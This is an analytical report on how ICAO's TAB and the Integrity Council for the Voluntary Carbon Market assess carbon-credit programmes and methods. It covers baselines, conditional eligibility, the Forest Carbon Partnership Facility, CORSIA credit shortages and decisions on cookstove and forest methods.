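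Forest programmes covering a whole country or province show why equivalence needs proof. They commonly base the baseline on emissions over several past years, which avoids the bias that forecasts can introduce. Suppose a province's annual emissions from deforestation over five years were 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 million tonnes. The average is 8 million, but if the trend continues, next year's emissions will be 5 million. A baseline set at the average would then be 3 million tonnes above business as usual, and the province could earn credits for a decline that was already under way.

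Where deforestation is rising, a historical average underestimates future losses. This may be happening in some heavily forested countries that have lost few trees so far because they are thinly populated or poor. Several programmes adjust the historical figure upwards for such places, known as high-forest, low-deforestation jurisdictions. Critics say that many of these forests face no imminent threat, so the adjustment creates credits for trees that nobody was going to cut. Defenders say that many of the forests are under imminent threat and that the newest adjustments are cautious.

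By August 2025, according to ICAO's clarifications, TAB had recommended two programmes that use such adjustments, one for every CORSIA period so far and the other on conditions. A few of its experts thought the adjusted baselines were not credible and should not be eligible yet. TAB kept its approach and decided to monitor the research. Three years of interpretation had produced clearer wording but had not settled the most contested case, which depends on predicting what would happen to a forest.

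A similar difficulty affects households that burn little fuel because they cannot afford more. Some methods allow for this "suppressed demand" by setting the baseline slightly above business as usual, on the view that a family should not lose credits because it was poor. Taken literally, the new guideline forbids this. In August 2024 TAB found limited clarity on how to combine suppressed demand with the guideline.

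### A body of interpretation

TAB explains interpretations like these in its reports to the Council, and ICAO compiles the clarifications in a dated public document arranged by criterion. ICAO replaced the September 2024 edition (ICAO, 2024) with a new one in November 2025. The clarifications fill more than thirty-five pages, compared with ten for the criteria and guidelines.

Interpretations of the criteria build up much as court rulings do. When an applicant's rules fit the text badly, TAB decides how to read the text, and later applicants can look up the decision. For instance, ICAO required that a programme had been "continuously governed and operational" for two years. In October 2020, TAB decided that a programme with two years of board meetings and one month of finished methods qualified. The methods had to be final but could be new. The guidelines now include this interpretation,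 as they do the interpretation of "conservative".

A programme that based its rules on the 2019 text could fairly complain that the requirement had changed. The text required a conservative estimate of business as usual, but the programme now had to show a level below it. Rewriting methods takes time and money, and developers who planned a project under the old rules may earn less than they expected.

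"Conservative" never had one agreed meaning, so assessors had to choose one, whether or not they disclosed it. If TAB had not disclosed its interpretation, applicants would have learned it when they were rejected. NewClimate Institute's *Options for Improving the Emission Unit Eligibility Criteria* (2020), a discussion paper on five of ICAO's criteria, had already called for clear wording to define minimum quality.

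The reply works well for a clarification like the one on "operational", but less well for baselines. TAB acknowledged that the new reading of baselines might be stricter, and a stricter requirement is in effect an amendment. ICAO softened the change by announcing it before enforcing it, applying it only to later periods, and having the Council adopt it formally. Formal adoption matters because only the Council may amend the criteria, so its advisers should not be able to make them stricter on their own.

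### When recognising bodies build on one another

ICAO took its wording on baselines from the Paris Agreement's rules. The Integrity Council in turn bases many of its programme requirements on ICAO's CORSIA criteria and adds its own. A programme that ICAO has already approved can supply evidence only on the additions.

This spares programmes from proving twice that their registries are secure. But a body that relies on ICAO's approval has to check its scope and date. If ICAO misjudged a programme's governance, the Integrity Council may repeat the mistake without having assessed the governance itself. The Integrity Council also influences ICAO. In August 2025 TAB took note of the Integrity Council's observations on cookstoves, so the two bodies are less independent of each other than they might seem when a programme has both approvals.

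In April 2026, the European Commission proposed accepting ICAO's list but narrowing it for European airlines. An official told the trade press that the Paris Agreement's Article 6 rules would be the quality standard (Carbon Pulse, *European Commission plans to use Article 6 as "benchmark"*, 2026). For CORSIA's first phase, 2024 to 2026, the draft excluded credits from high-forest, low-deforestation programmes. A few TAB experts had already expressed doubts about these credits. The Commission argued in the draft, quoted by Argus, that "crediting the mere existence of stocks does not contribute to addressing climate change."

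The draft also restricted stove credits that assumed too much non-renewable wood. Developers could make a project eligible by cancelling some of its credits until the total matched a more cautious assumption. Even so, the Commission estimated that only about 10% of existing credits would qualify. A Commission official told Argus on 24 April that these were preliminary ideas and not an official position.

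The Commission set a broader condition for the second phase, which starts in 2027. Airlines could use only credits from the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism or from programmes demonstrably aligned with its standards, according to Abatable, a carbon-market firm. This condition could be hard to apply because the mechanism had only two adopted methods by the middle of 2026. For most project types, a programme would therefore have to show alignment with general standards rather than with a specific method.

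IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, objected to the principle and asked the EU on 1 July to avoid any restrictions beyond ICAO's. By the middle of that month the Commission had dropped its extra conditions on forest and stove credits for the first phase, 2024 to 2026, but kept its rules for the second, according to minutes of a committee meeting reported by S&P Global (2026) on 15 July. According to the minutes, this was a gesture of goodwill to member states, which the Commission hoped would vote for the draft in the autumn. At that point the draft bound no airline. A separate proposal of 17 July, described in Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms*, concerns which flights fall under the EU's own emissions trading system and which under CORSIA.

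The proposal affected the market without becoming law. S&P Global heard on 14 July that first-phase credits likely to satisfy the EU were worth $5 to $6 a tonne more than the rest. A trader told it that European airlines would not commit to credits before knowing which ones they could use. After news that the EU had proposed removing the additional criteria, the price of first-phase credits rose to $11.60 from $9.70 a week earlier, according to Fastmarkets' *EU proposes removing additional CORSIA credit quality criteria for Phase 1*, although Asian airlines were also buying that month.

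Minimum criteria leave jurisdictions free to be stricter, and the Commission was using that freedom. The drawback is that "eligible" can then mean different things in different jurisdictions. Timing also matters, because first-phase conditions would have arrived when the phase was nearly over and airlines might already have bought the credits, whereas airlines could at least have some notice of second-phase conditions.

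### The food-safety guidelines of 2021

Food regulators deal with a milder version of this problem. Many retailers want their suppliers to hold certificates from private food-safety programmes, whose audit results might be useful to government inspectors. In 2021 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards for two UN agencies, adopted its *Principles and Guidelines for the Assessment and Use of Voluntary Third-Party Assurance Programmes*.

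Under these guidelines, a government that wants to use a private programme's information first assesses the programme's governance, how it sets its standards, who accredits the certifying firms, how audits work, and how it will share its data. If satisfied, the government might inspect certified factories less often and spend the time on others. It remains responsible for food safety, and private certificates do not replace its controls. The guidelines do not require governments to use these programmes or companies to join them.

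Codex's headings are close to ICAO's first layer, but the decisions based on them have smaller consequences. ICAO's decision determines whether an airline has met its obligation. A food regulator's decision changes an inspector's timetable, and the inspector can go back to the factory if a programme turns out to be poor. Codex can therefore let each government decide how demanding to be for its intended use. ICAO has to set the same requirements for every country, because competing airlines in different countries must be able to use the same credits.

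### Signs of badly written criteria

A criterion and its guideline can contradict each other. In 2019 ICAO required every credit to go beyond what the law mandated, but the guideline listed this legal test as one of five, of which a programme needed only "one or more". TAB then found programmes that waived the test wherever governments did not enforce the law. It accepted these programmes for the pilot phase but applied the criterion in full afterwards. The current guideline makes the legal test compulsory.

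A criterion can also be so demanding that no programme meets it. In ICAO's first assessment, in 2019, no programme had everything it needed to prevent double claiming, partly because governments had not finished the Paris Agreement's own rules. ICAO's Technical Advisory Body still recommended six programmes, but only for reductions made before 2021. The criterion was sound, but programmes could not yet meet it. Without this temporary arrangement, ICAO would have had either no credits or a criterion that it openly ignored.

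Applicants can also meet the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. ICAO requires registries to record certain data about each cancelled credit so that it can add up the figures worldwide. Some registries provided only a blank text box for part of the data. TAB conceded in 2025 that this met the letter of the requirement, but airlines would have to type in the entries by hand, which invites errors. Drafters can catch some of these problems by asking how an applicant could meet each criterion with the least effort. If a criterion requires only disclosure, for example, an applicant can meet it by publishing a bad rule.

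Figures in the criteria can go out of date. The $5 million figure for liability insurance dates from the 2019 text. Since then, some programmes have promised to buy replacement credits if their buffer pools run out, or to monitor stored carbon for decades. In August 2025 TAB suggested that the amount might need review, but the 2026 text still uses it.

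## Assessing applicants and granting recognition

ICAO's criteria leave a good deal to judgment, so the outcome of an application depends partly on who applies them and how. When the Council adopted the criteria in March 2019, it also set up the Technical Advisory Body (TAB). National governments nominate its 19 members and the Council approves them, according to ICAO (2026). TAB assesses applicants and makes recommendations to the Council, which decides. ICAO's *Technical Advisory Body (TAB) Procedures* (2024) sets out the steps.

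### The call, the comments and the screening

ICAO takes applications once a year, in a window of about a month, so that TAB can assess the applicants side by side. In 2026 the window ran from 9 February to 9 March, for programmes that wanted to supply credits for 2027 to 2029. Each three-year compliance period has two calls, one in the year before it starts and one in its first year, so a programme that misses the first call or fails the assessment can still apply early in the period.

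The application form has questions on every criterion and guideline. A complete answer has a written summary, a ticked box if the procedure is fully in place, and evidence. TAB should be able to find the procedure in the programme's own standards, templates, website or registry. The programme lists the types of activity it wants TAB to assess and those it wants to leave out on separate spreadsheets. A programme with sound rules for landfill gas and doubtful ones for forests can therefore apply for landfill gas alone.

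ICAO publishes the applications, except for commercially sensitive material, and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. According to ICAO's timetable, the 2026 comment period ran from 10 March to 10 April. TAB must consider the comments and forward them to the Council with its recommendations, but ICAO does not have to reply to them.

Meanwhile TAB screens the applicants with six questions:

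1. Is the applicant a programme in its own right, rather than a project developer, a retailer or an organisation that relies wholly on another programme's rules?
2. Does it have registered or planned projects that fit the dates for the compliance period?
3. Does it have a working registry?
4. Has it published its methods, including some that it approved through its own process?
5. Has it published its other procedures, such as those for public comment, accrediting auditors, leakage, baselines and letters from host countries?
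6. If anything is unfinished or about to change substantially, when will it be ready?

These questions stop an organisation from copying another programme wholesale and applying under a new name. Programmes may still rely on methods from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), but they need procedures for responding to later changes in those methods and for reporting publicly what they did (ICAO, 2025).

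TAB then sorts the applicants into three categories. Working programmes with stable rules go forward to a full assessment. Programmes still under development may also go forward if several procedures are in place and the rest are due soon, but TAB may not be able to finish assessing them in time. Applicants that TAB cannot assess in their current form go no further.

Programmes that governments run or have endorsed go through the same process, but TAB takes their domestic law into account. Under a resolution of ICAO's Assembly, credits from the UN's climate mechanisms are eligible as long as they align with the Council's decisions, including those on double counting and dates. TAB gives technical advice on whether they do.

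### How TAB reaches a finding

TAB divides the work by subject. One sub-group covers governance, safeguards, transparency and the legal nature of credits. Others cover audits and registries, methods and baselines, permanence and leakage, and double counting. Each member joins at least one sub-group, and each sub-group examines every programme under assessment. The same people therefore judge leakage in every programme, which should mean programmes are treated more consistently than if each expert assessed only a few.

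The drawback is that nobody has to read a whole application at the start. One sub-group might find a generous baseline tolerable and another might accept a small buffer pool, and the TAB might not notice the combination until it meets in full.

Each member first scores the programme alone on the relevant criteria and guidelines, using a standard table with the options "demonstrated", "partially demonstrated", "not demonstrated", "willing to put in place" and "not applicable". "Partially demonstrated" is reserved for cases such as a programme that has a proper leakage deduction for cookstove projects but none for forest projects, because TAB can then approve the cookstove projects and exclude the forest ones. Members should not use it merely because they are undecided or lack information.

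The sub-group's organiser combines the tables. If members disagree, the organiser looks for a common view and, failing that, records the split, for example three members for "demonstrated" and two for "not demonstrated", with each side's reasons. The full TAB discusses the results and questions the programme in writing or in an interview. After the programme answers, the organisers try again to settle any remaining disagreements, and TAB's chair and vice-chair draft the report. TAB normally agrees its recommendations in person in Montréal.

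Before those recommendations go to the Council, each programme may withdraw methods or types of activity from its application. It has to choose without knowing what TAB will recommend, although TAB's questions will have given it some idea.

TAB's report may not compare applicants, and it gives majority and minority views only where members failed to agree. In the 2025 round, according to ICAO's record of the decision, the Council also heard an oral report from its Climate and Environment Committee before accepting TAB's recommendations. ICAO then asks each approved programme to accept its terms in writing, and lists the programme only after it has done so. ICAO words this request to avoid implying that the programme can appeal. The 2026 round took about nine months from the opening of the call to the Council's decision in November.

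### Why TAB is cautious and does not give advice

TAB must be very confident that a programme meets the criteria before recommending it. This rule makes sense because accepting a weak programme does more harm than rejecting a sound one. A sound programme that is rejected can improve its evidence and apply again. If TAB accepts a weak one, airlines may cancel millions of credits that represent no emissions reduction, and somebody then has to discover the error and pay to correct it. However, each sound programme that TAB rejects leaves fewer credits for airlines to buy.

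An applicant may describe the changes it plans and when it will make them, but TAB may decide eligibility based only on what is already in place.

TAB may explain the assessment and the form to applicants, but as far as possible it should also avoid suggesting how a programme should design rules that are still under development. An assessor who suggested a rule would later have to judge it, and might find it awkward to fail it. Other applicants would want the same help. If every programme adopted TAB's suggestions, they would all share any mistakes in them, which would remove one of the advantages of recognising several schemes.

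In practice, assessment is hard to separate from advice. When TAB finds a fault, it can recommend that the Council ask for a specific change, and some of these requests are quite detailed.

### The possible outcomes

TAB can recommend one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When TAB recommends it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately eligible | The programme meets the criteria, sometimes only for part of what it does | ICAO lists the programme once it has accepted the terms |
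| Conditionally eligible | One or two problems remain, and the programme can solve them soon | ICAO lists the programme only after TAB has confirmed the changes |
| Invited to re-apply | There are more problems, or they need redesign, public consultation or a long time | The programme makes the changes, then submits a new application in a later call |
| Not recommended | TAB could not assess the applicant, because it is at too early a stage or lacks key elements | The applicant can ask TAB to confirm the reasons |

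Every programme, even one that is immediately eligible, must meet general conditions on dates and has its own exclusions. The Council approved both the American Carbon Registry (now called ACR) and the Verified Carbon Standard for 2027 to 2029, and ACR announced that all of its active methods were eligible.

The Verified Carbon Standard's approval was narrower. ESG Post's *ICAO reaffirms verified carbon standard eligibility for CORSIA phase two* lists several exclusions, including a method for retiring coal-fired power plants early, which TAB was due to review in 2026. The approval also excluded cookstove projects that use a particular CDM tool to estimate the share of non-renewable wood, and projects without quantitative evidence that their baselines were below business as usual. According to Verra, the organisation that runs the standard, ICAO lifted some exclusions from the previous phase.

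Because of such exclusions, an airline cannot tell from a programme's name whether it can use a credit. It has to check the project type, method, dates and host-country letter, or rely on the programme's label.

### The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility

The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, which the World Bank manages, issues credits to large forest programmes in developing countries. ICAO recognised it for CORSIA's pilot phase, 2021 to 2023, but only for reductions made up to 2020. The facility had to apply again for the first phase, 2024 to 2026.

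ICAO's *Recommendations on CORSIA Eligible Emissions Units* (2026) reports that the Facility applied in April 2023 and that the Council made it conditionally eligible that November, with a list of changes to make. The Facility submitted revised procedures in April 2024. In November 2024 the Council kept the approval conditional and updated the list.

One outstanding request was that anyone who looked up a batch of credits on the public pages of the Facility's registry should be able to find its monitoring and verification reports. In March 2025 the Facility submitted changes to the registry, along with clearer rules on double counting and host-country letters. It also described an agreement to reissue its credits on another programme's registry.

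TAB now found that the Facility met the criteria on tracking credits and on counting each tonne only once. It found the Facility consistent with "most, but not all" of the criterion on baselines, which by then required them to be below business as usual. It nevertheless recommended immediate eligibility in a report dated January 2026. The Council approved the Facility in April, together with a second World Bank forest programme, the BioCarbon Fund Initiative for Sustainable Forest Landscapes (ISFL), according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026).

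The approval covers reductions made from 2021 to 2026 and carries the same conditions on host-country letters and corresponding adjustments as Gold Standard's approval. ICAO also excluded credits from any forest programme without a mechanism that will deal with reversals until at least the end of 2037. The World Bank must supervise this mechanism, and independent verifiers must check the forests periodically.

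TAB asked for four further changes that the Facility did not have to make before ICAO listed it:

- show that its baselines are conservative and below business as usual, by the time it applied for 2027 to 2029;
- publish the assumptions and formulas behind its tool for rating the risk of reversal;
- make sure that host-country letters contain everything ICAO requires;
- explain when and how it will compare countries' emissions reports with the credits it has issued.

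Every programme had the same deadline on baselines, so the extra time was not special treatment. However, it allowed airlines to use credits whose baseline rules TAB had not found fully consistent with the criterion. Few buyers would have learned this from the announcement by ISFL (2026), which said the approval confirmed that both World Bank standards met ICAO's criteria.

The process took three years, and the Facility was conditionally eligible for 29 months of it. That is a long time for a status that ICAO's procedures recommend for problems a programme can solve in the near term. When full approval came, less than nine months of the 2024 to 2026 period remained, though airlines have until the end of January 2028 to cancel credits for it. The wait led to changes that outsiders can check, such as the reports on the registry. In March 2023 the Council similarly made Gold Standard conditionally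 eligible for the 2024 to 2026 period, and it gave full approval in November 2024.

### The record to November 2026

By April 2026 the number of eligible programmes had grown from the original six to eleven for 2021 to 2023 and ten for 2024 to 2026, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Units Informal Summary Table* (2026). The list for the later period omits the CDM, China's national crediting programme and SOCIALCARBON, and adds Thailand's programme and Isometric.

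Only four programmes were eligible for 2027 to 2029: the American Carbon Registry, Architecture for REDD+ Transactions, Gold Standard and the Verified Carbon Standard. All four had been re-assessed in 2025. ICAO's web page on that round, *Technical Advisory Body (TAB)*, records four submissions, so every programme that applied succeeded. The approvals alone don't show whether the test is easy for programmes already on the list or whether those programmes had learned what TAB wants, as Gold Standard had through its long conditional period.

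New applicants have fared worse. ICAO received eleven responses to its 2024 call, according to its *TAB 2024*. The *TAB Report* on that round names six applicants that TAB could not fully assess because they were at an early stage or lacked key elements of a crediting programme. Three of the six applied again in 2026: the International Carbon Registry, C-Capsule in a joint application, and the Ecosystem Restoration Standard under its new name, Equitable Earth.

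ICAO reported that the 2026 call attracted 25 applications. The applicants included all six programmes that were eligible for 2024 to 2026 but not yet for 2027 to 2029, such as the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility. Cercarbono, which was still conditionally eligible for 2024 to 2026, also applied. The other 18 applicants included Zimbabwe's Carbon Markets Authority and a voluntary programme of the Russian Federation.

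TAB reported on the round in September 2026. In November the Council accepted TAB's recommendations and approved changes to the list, so the April counts predate that decision. The number for 2024 to 2026 may still rise. TAB has stopped inviting new applications for that period, but ICAO's *TAB Recommendations* of August 2025 allowed it to recommend applicants from the 2026 round for the earlier period too.

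### Ten programmes and too few credits

Each condition on a programme's credits reduces what airlines can buy. Suppose a newly recognised programme has issued 10 million credits. If 6 million meet the date conditions, and exclusions remove 2 million of those, 4 million are within scope. If host governments have authorised only 1 million of the remaining credits, airlines can use at most 1 million.

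Airlines face a severe shortage of CORSIA credits. On 30 October 2026, IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimated that airlines would need credits for between 169.5 million and 214.8 million tonnes to cover 2024 to 2026. Only about 43 million credits, between a fifth and a quarter of that demand, carried the CORSIA tag, according to CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2* (2026). Supply is growing slowly, from the 38 million that IATA (2026) reported in July.

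Airlines would benefit from more and cheaper credits, so IATA has an interest in stressing the shortage. But Reuters reached a similar estimate from ICAO's data and interviews with more than two dozen people who know the sector. It reported in *First global airline emissions scheme faces 'a litmus test'* (2026) that supply would meet at most a quarter of demand.

Authorisation by host governments is a main bottleneck. *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply* (Thome, 2026) reports IATA's count of 42 suitable authorisation letters by August, covering 72 million credits, up from 40 million at the start of the year. Even if all 72 million became usable, they would cover only 34% to 42% of the demand. Before an authorised credit can be used, the reductions must also be verified, and the programme needs proof of the corresponding adjustment or a guarantee. These requirements probably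 explain part of the gap between the 72 million authorised credits and the 43 million with a tag.

Reuters found that only 11 countries could supply credits. Some governments are reluctant to authorise many credits because they may need the reductions for their own climate targets. Their caution is reasonable, because a country that sells a cheap reduction now may have to make a more expensive one later to meet its target.

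ICAO's criteria are partly responsible for the shortage, since the letter is one of ICAO's requirements. A trader told Reuters that only about 5% of existing credits qualified for government-mandated schemes such as CORSIA. Admitting more programmes would do little about the missing letters. Dropping the requirement would bring more credits onto the market, but it would also let a country and an airline claim the same tonne.

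The credits were selling for only about $12 to $13 a tonne in November. Analysts told Reuters that uncertainty had made airlines hesitate to buy and that prices would probably rise as the uncertainty cleared. Airlines still had more than a year before they had to cancel credits, and governments were still deciding on penalties. Britain had proposed a penalty of £100 for every tonne an airline failed to cover.

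In October 2026, ICAO joined IATA's alliance for increasing the supply of credits, which has more than 80 participants. The alliance helps governments authorise credits and account for them, which is useful and separate from assessing programmes. But ICAO also decides which credits count, and it has now publicly committed itself to increasing their supply, while TAB's rule of caution is hardest to follow when credits are scarce.

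### Objections to conditional approval and to secrecy

Conditional approval can seem premature because, once it is granted, the programme spends money on the changes, host countries begin to plan on sales, and a final refusal becomes harder.

ICAO's practice addresses much of this. A conditionally eligible programme is not on the list of suppliers, and airlines cannot use its credits. The Council has also been willing to keep programmes waiting, including both World Bank programmes in November 2024. The April 2026 table still listed a joint programme of Japan and Mongolia as only conditionally eligible for 2021 to 2023, more than two years after that period ended. Without conditional status, a programme with one faulty procedure would have to repeat the whole annual process to correct it.

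Leaving requests open after ICAO has listed a programme is harder to defend, because airlines can already use the credits. ICAO's main leverage is then that the programme needs a new approval for the next period. This should work on the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, which applied again in 2026, but less well on a programme that planned to leave the market after 2026.

The other objection is that outsiders can see what goes into an assessment and what comes out, but little of what happens in between. Only TAB's members and ICAO's staff can see the working documents. After the Council's decision, ICAO publishes the public's comments but not the programmes' replies. A forest scientist who points out a flaw in a baseline method may never learn whether TAB rejected the point or the programme answered it well. Because TAB's report may not compare applicants, buyers can't easily tell which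 programmes only just passed.

ICAO publishes the applications, TAB's recommendations in all six UN working languages, and a running compilation of how TAB interprets the criteria. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's weakness on baselines, for example, is known because TAB reported it. A programme that is conditionally approved or invited to re-apply can also ask which guidelines it failed to meet.

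Some secrecy may be justified. Governments nominate TAB's members and also run some of the applicants, so members may judge more freely if outsiders can't see how each of them scored a programme. TAB's chair can report serious concerns about a member's conflicts of interest to the Council, but this protects against bias only if somebody inside notices it. ICAO could publish TAB's final score on each criterion without members' names, which would show outsiders where a programme was weak and still let members disagree in private.

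## Checking the methods inside a recognised scheme

Like ICAO, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) has recognised Gold Standard. But it rejected AMS-II.G, the method used for the Malawi stove credits that Japan Airlines used. ICVCM's *Assessment Status*, whose list of methods dates from August 2025, shows that the rejection covers every version from 1 to 13.1.

The two bodies disagree because ICAO approves a whole programme, apart from any exclusions, while a credit can carry the Integrity Council's label only after the Council has approved both the programme and the method.

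### How a weak method gets through

A scheme's rulebook usually includes rules for methods, which may require conservative assumptions, public comment and expert review. An assessor can confirm that these rules exist and that the scheme follows them. But two stove methods can go through the same review and still assume very different shares of non-renewable wood. An assessor who checks only the rulebook would miss an error in that number, because it is set within the individual method.

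Suppose, with invented figures, that a scheme has issued 100 credits. Sixty come from a sound method and deliver 0.9 tonnes each. The other forty come from a weak method and deliver 0.2 tonnes each:

60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2 = 54 + 8 = 62 tonnes.

If the recognising body excludes the weak method, the remaining 60 credits deliver 54 tonnes, which raises the average from 0.62 to 0.9 tonnes per credit. A buyer who still needs 100 credits and can find another 40 of the same quality gets 90 tonnes. If no more are available, the exclusion worsens a shortage and cuts off income from projects that were delivering 8 real tonnes.

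The average of 0.62 probably makes the unreformed scheme look better than it is. When a method yields more credits from the same stove, the developer can sell each one for less. A buyer who takes the cheapest 40 credits gets 8 tonnes.

Checking each method also misses differences between individual projects, because the figure of 0.9 is also an average. Some projects under the sound method may deliver almost nothing, and a few under the weak one may be excellent.

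### The Integrity Council's two approvals

ICVCM's *Assessment Procedure* (2024) sets out what the Integrity Council calls a "two tick" process, in which the first tick is for the programme. ICVCM's *How we assess carbon-crediting programs* estimates that this takes at least two months for programmes that ICAO has already recognised and at least four for the rest. Assessment has often taken much longer. For example, Cercarbono, a Colombian programme, was already under assessment in June 2025 and received approval in July 2026.

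Programmes change their rules to pass assessment. ICVCM (2026), a document from August 2026, lists the changes by programme. Plan Vivo, a Scottish programme for community land projects, raised its liability insurance to $5 million. Isometric stopped requiring a login to read its methods. The Global Carbon Council dropped the fee it charged Indigenous peoples for filing a grievance, and Cercarbono now requires at least 40 years of monitoring for forest and farm projects that could release the carbon they store. These are real improvements, but few would change the number of credits a given stove earns.

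That number depends on the method, which needs the second tick. The Integrity Council began by sorting more than 100 methods into 29 categories, such as efficient cookstoves or landfill gas, as S&P Global (2024) reported. A working group then proposed one of three routes for each category:

- an internal assessment by the Integrity Council's staff and experts, which is the quicker route and the one that landfill gas took;
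- a deeper review by one of six working groups that include outside specialists, which most forest and stove methods went through;
- a place at the back of the queue, for categories that looked very unlikely to pass.

Assessors can change how they review a method as they learn more, and a revised method does not always need the full review. Verra's new stove method, VM0050, passed after an internal assessment, even though a working group had handled most of the other stove methods.

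The working groups read the methods alongside academic research, the programmes' documents and material from ratings agencies. Their assessment goes to a committee of the Governing Board, and the programme sees a draft report and can respond to it. The Board can then approve the method, refuse it, or make approval depend on *remedial action*, which means that the programme has to change the method and come back for another decision. A programme facing refusal or remedial action can ask for a hearing first. The Climate Action Reserve's forest protocol for Mexico won approval in 2025 after remedial action, according to ICVCM's *Integrity Council approves six carbon dioxide removal methodologies*.

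The Board can also approve a method with conditions. The method stays the same, but only credits that meet a further test receive the label, so one approved method can produce both labelled and unlabelled credits.

Board members who come from companies in the market do not vote on assessments. Independent members receive the voting link only after declaring that they have no conflict of interest, according to the report of the July Board meeting (ICVCM, 2026). The evaluation reports stay confidential. The Integrity Council argues that this protects the people involved from repercussions, an argument that also applies to ICAO's experts. The Council publishes its decision on every method, with any conditions, so outsiders can see where a programme is weak even if they can't follow all of the reasoning.

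Finally, the programme labels eligible credits in its registry and is responsible for labelling them correctly. The Integrity Council can check a sample, or search the registry's data for credits that should not have the label. The programme has five working days to correct an incorrect label.

### Thirteen programmes, but few labelled credits

By July 2026 the Integrity Council had approved 13 programmes and 41 methods and found that 25 methods did not meet its requirements, according to ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces CCP-Eligible program decisions*. On 12 August Verra (2026) announced approval of two more of its methods, for rice growing and landfill gas, which probably brings the number of approved methods to at least 43.

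The approved programmes account for more than 95% of all credits ever issued in the voluntary market, but only about 115 million credits had been approved for the label. The Integrity Council puts BioCarbon Standard's 85 million credits at about 3.5% of the market and Cercarbono's 130 million at about 7%, which implies a total of between 1.9 and 2.4 billion. On those figures, 5% or 6% of issued credits had been approved for the label.

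Many of the other 94% belong to methods that nobody has submitted or that the Integrity Council has not yet assessed, and many had already been used, so they should not be read as failures. The 95% is also less impressive than it looks, because the approval of BioCarbon Standard covers only projects registered under version 4.1 of its rules or later. That version came out in July 2026, so hardly any of the standard's 85 million existing credits can benefit.

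The count of labelled credits is an estimate from MSCI, a company that sells carbon-market data and ratings. MSCI put the number of retired or cancelled credits at 53 million in January 2026 and 44 million in April. Retirement is permanent, so the true number cannot have fallen.

Most approvals went to new versions of methods that had issued few or no credits. When an older method passed, the conditions often excluded most of the credits it had issued. The decisions in the table come from ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces assessment decisions on Reforestation, Improved Forest Management*, except for the last three rows, which come from ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions*, covering May 2026.

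| Method | Decision | Credits already issued that can carry the label |
|---|---|---|
| ACR, management of US forests, version 2.0 | Approved with conditions | 2.7 million of 13.3 million |
| Gold Standard, water management in rice fields | Approved with conditions | None of about 50,000 |
| Methane from coal mines, as used by Verra | Approved with conditions | Few of about 6.44 million |
| Verra, renewable electricity (revised method) | Approved with conditions | None |
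| ART TREES, forests with little past deforestation | Remedial action required | None of 58.4 million |

The 25 refusals understate how much the process has excluded, because programmes can withdraw a method before the Board decides. Verra withdrew an older stove method and early versions of its biochar method, though a later biochar version passed. Amy Merrill, the Integrity Council's chief executive, told S&P Global in October 2025 that labelled credits were scarce because some large programmes had held back while they moved projects onto newer methods. She expected supply to grow from 2026. Growth has been modest so far, with MSCI's estimate rising from 105 million in January to 115 million in July.

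### Renewable energy: refused in 2024, admitted in 2026

In July 2024 the Board refused several methods for renewable electricity, including some that originated in the CDM, on grounds of additionality. Wind and solar power had become cheap enough in many places to attract investors without carbon income, and the Board wanted a more reliable test of which projects still needed that income.

Verra revised one of the CDM methods, and the Board approved the result in May 2026. A developer now has to use Verra's updated additionality tool and show that income from credits decisively improves the project's finances and lifts them to the level investors require. Suppose investors want a return of 10%. A wind farm that would earn 8% without credits and 10.5% with them passes. One that would earn 12% anyway does not need the credits, and one whose return rises from 8% to 8.2% gains so little from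 them that they are unlikely to be the reason it was built.

This is a much better test than asking whether wind farms are common in the province. It still relies on the developer's forecasts of costs and electricity prices, and the developer has an interest in the result. The auditor can compare the forecasts with contracts and market data but can't observe the investor's true reasons.

### Forest protection

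Forest protection projects, known as REDD+ projects, earn credits for deforestation that did not happen. In November 2024 the Board approved three REDD+ methods, none of which had yet been used to issue credits. S&P Global reported that the Integrity Council conceded at the time that no existing REDD+ credits were strong enough.

The Board had judged only documents, as a body does when it reads a rulebook, though in more detail, so one could object that nobody could know how these methods would perform. But waiting for results would have meant years in which developers had no reason to leave the old methods. There was also a specific reason to expect the new methods to perform better. Under older methods, developers could often choose the area their forest was compared with, and an area with heavy logging gave them a high baseline. Under VM0048, one of the approved methods, Verra sets the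 baseline from deforestation data for the whole jurisdiction. This removes one well-known way of inflating credits, although the jurisdiction's future deforestation is still a forecast.

The Board was stricter about forests that have lost few trees so far. ART TREES, a programme for whole countries and provinces, allows raised baselines for these forests, but in May 2026 the Board found that they did not meet its requirements. For the baselines to pass, ART must make each participant supply evidence that past emissions significantly underestimate future ones, and auditors must judge whether the evidence confirms a significant threat during the first crediting period.

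ICAO accepts such credits despite the doubts of a few of its own experts, so one recognising body has admitted 58.4 million credits in principle while another, given the same facts, has excluded them all. The Integrity Council's remedy seems to answer the critics better, since it would let a threatened forest qualify and keep out one that nobody was going to cut. A government that has looked after a remote forest for decades may reasonably reply that it will earn nothing until loggers arrive. Crediting cannot easily solve that problem, because a credit is supposed to represent a change in emissions. Paying for good stewardship probably needs another kind of finance.

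### Cookstoves

The Board refused AMS-II.G and Gold Standard's simplified stove method. It approved Verra's VM0050, several versions of Gold Standard's TPDDTEC method, and a Gold Standard method based on metering the fuel or electricity each household uses.

These choices only partly fit the findings of *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (2024). Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya compared five stove methods with published research on how much wood households burn, how often they use the new stove and how much of the wood grows back. They estimated that the projects in their sample received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have, so each credit represented about 0.11 tonnes. The largest cause was assuming too high a share of non-renewable wood. Projects that metered their fuel came closest to the researchers' estimates, at 1.5 times.

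The study therefore supports the refusal of AMS-II.G and the approval of the metered method. It is less reassuring about TPDDTEC, which was also among the five and does not require a meter on every stove. The Board's defenders could answer that the estimate describes past projects with past values for non-renewable wood, and that a project using cautious values under the same method would receive far fewer credits. That is a fair response on the largest source of error, but it does less to address households that keep using the old fire beside the new stove, which surveys tend to miss.

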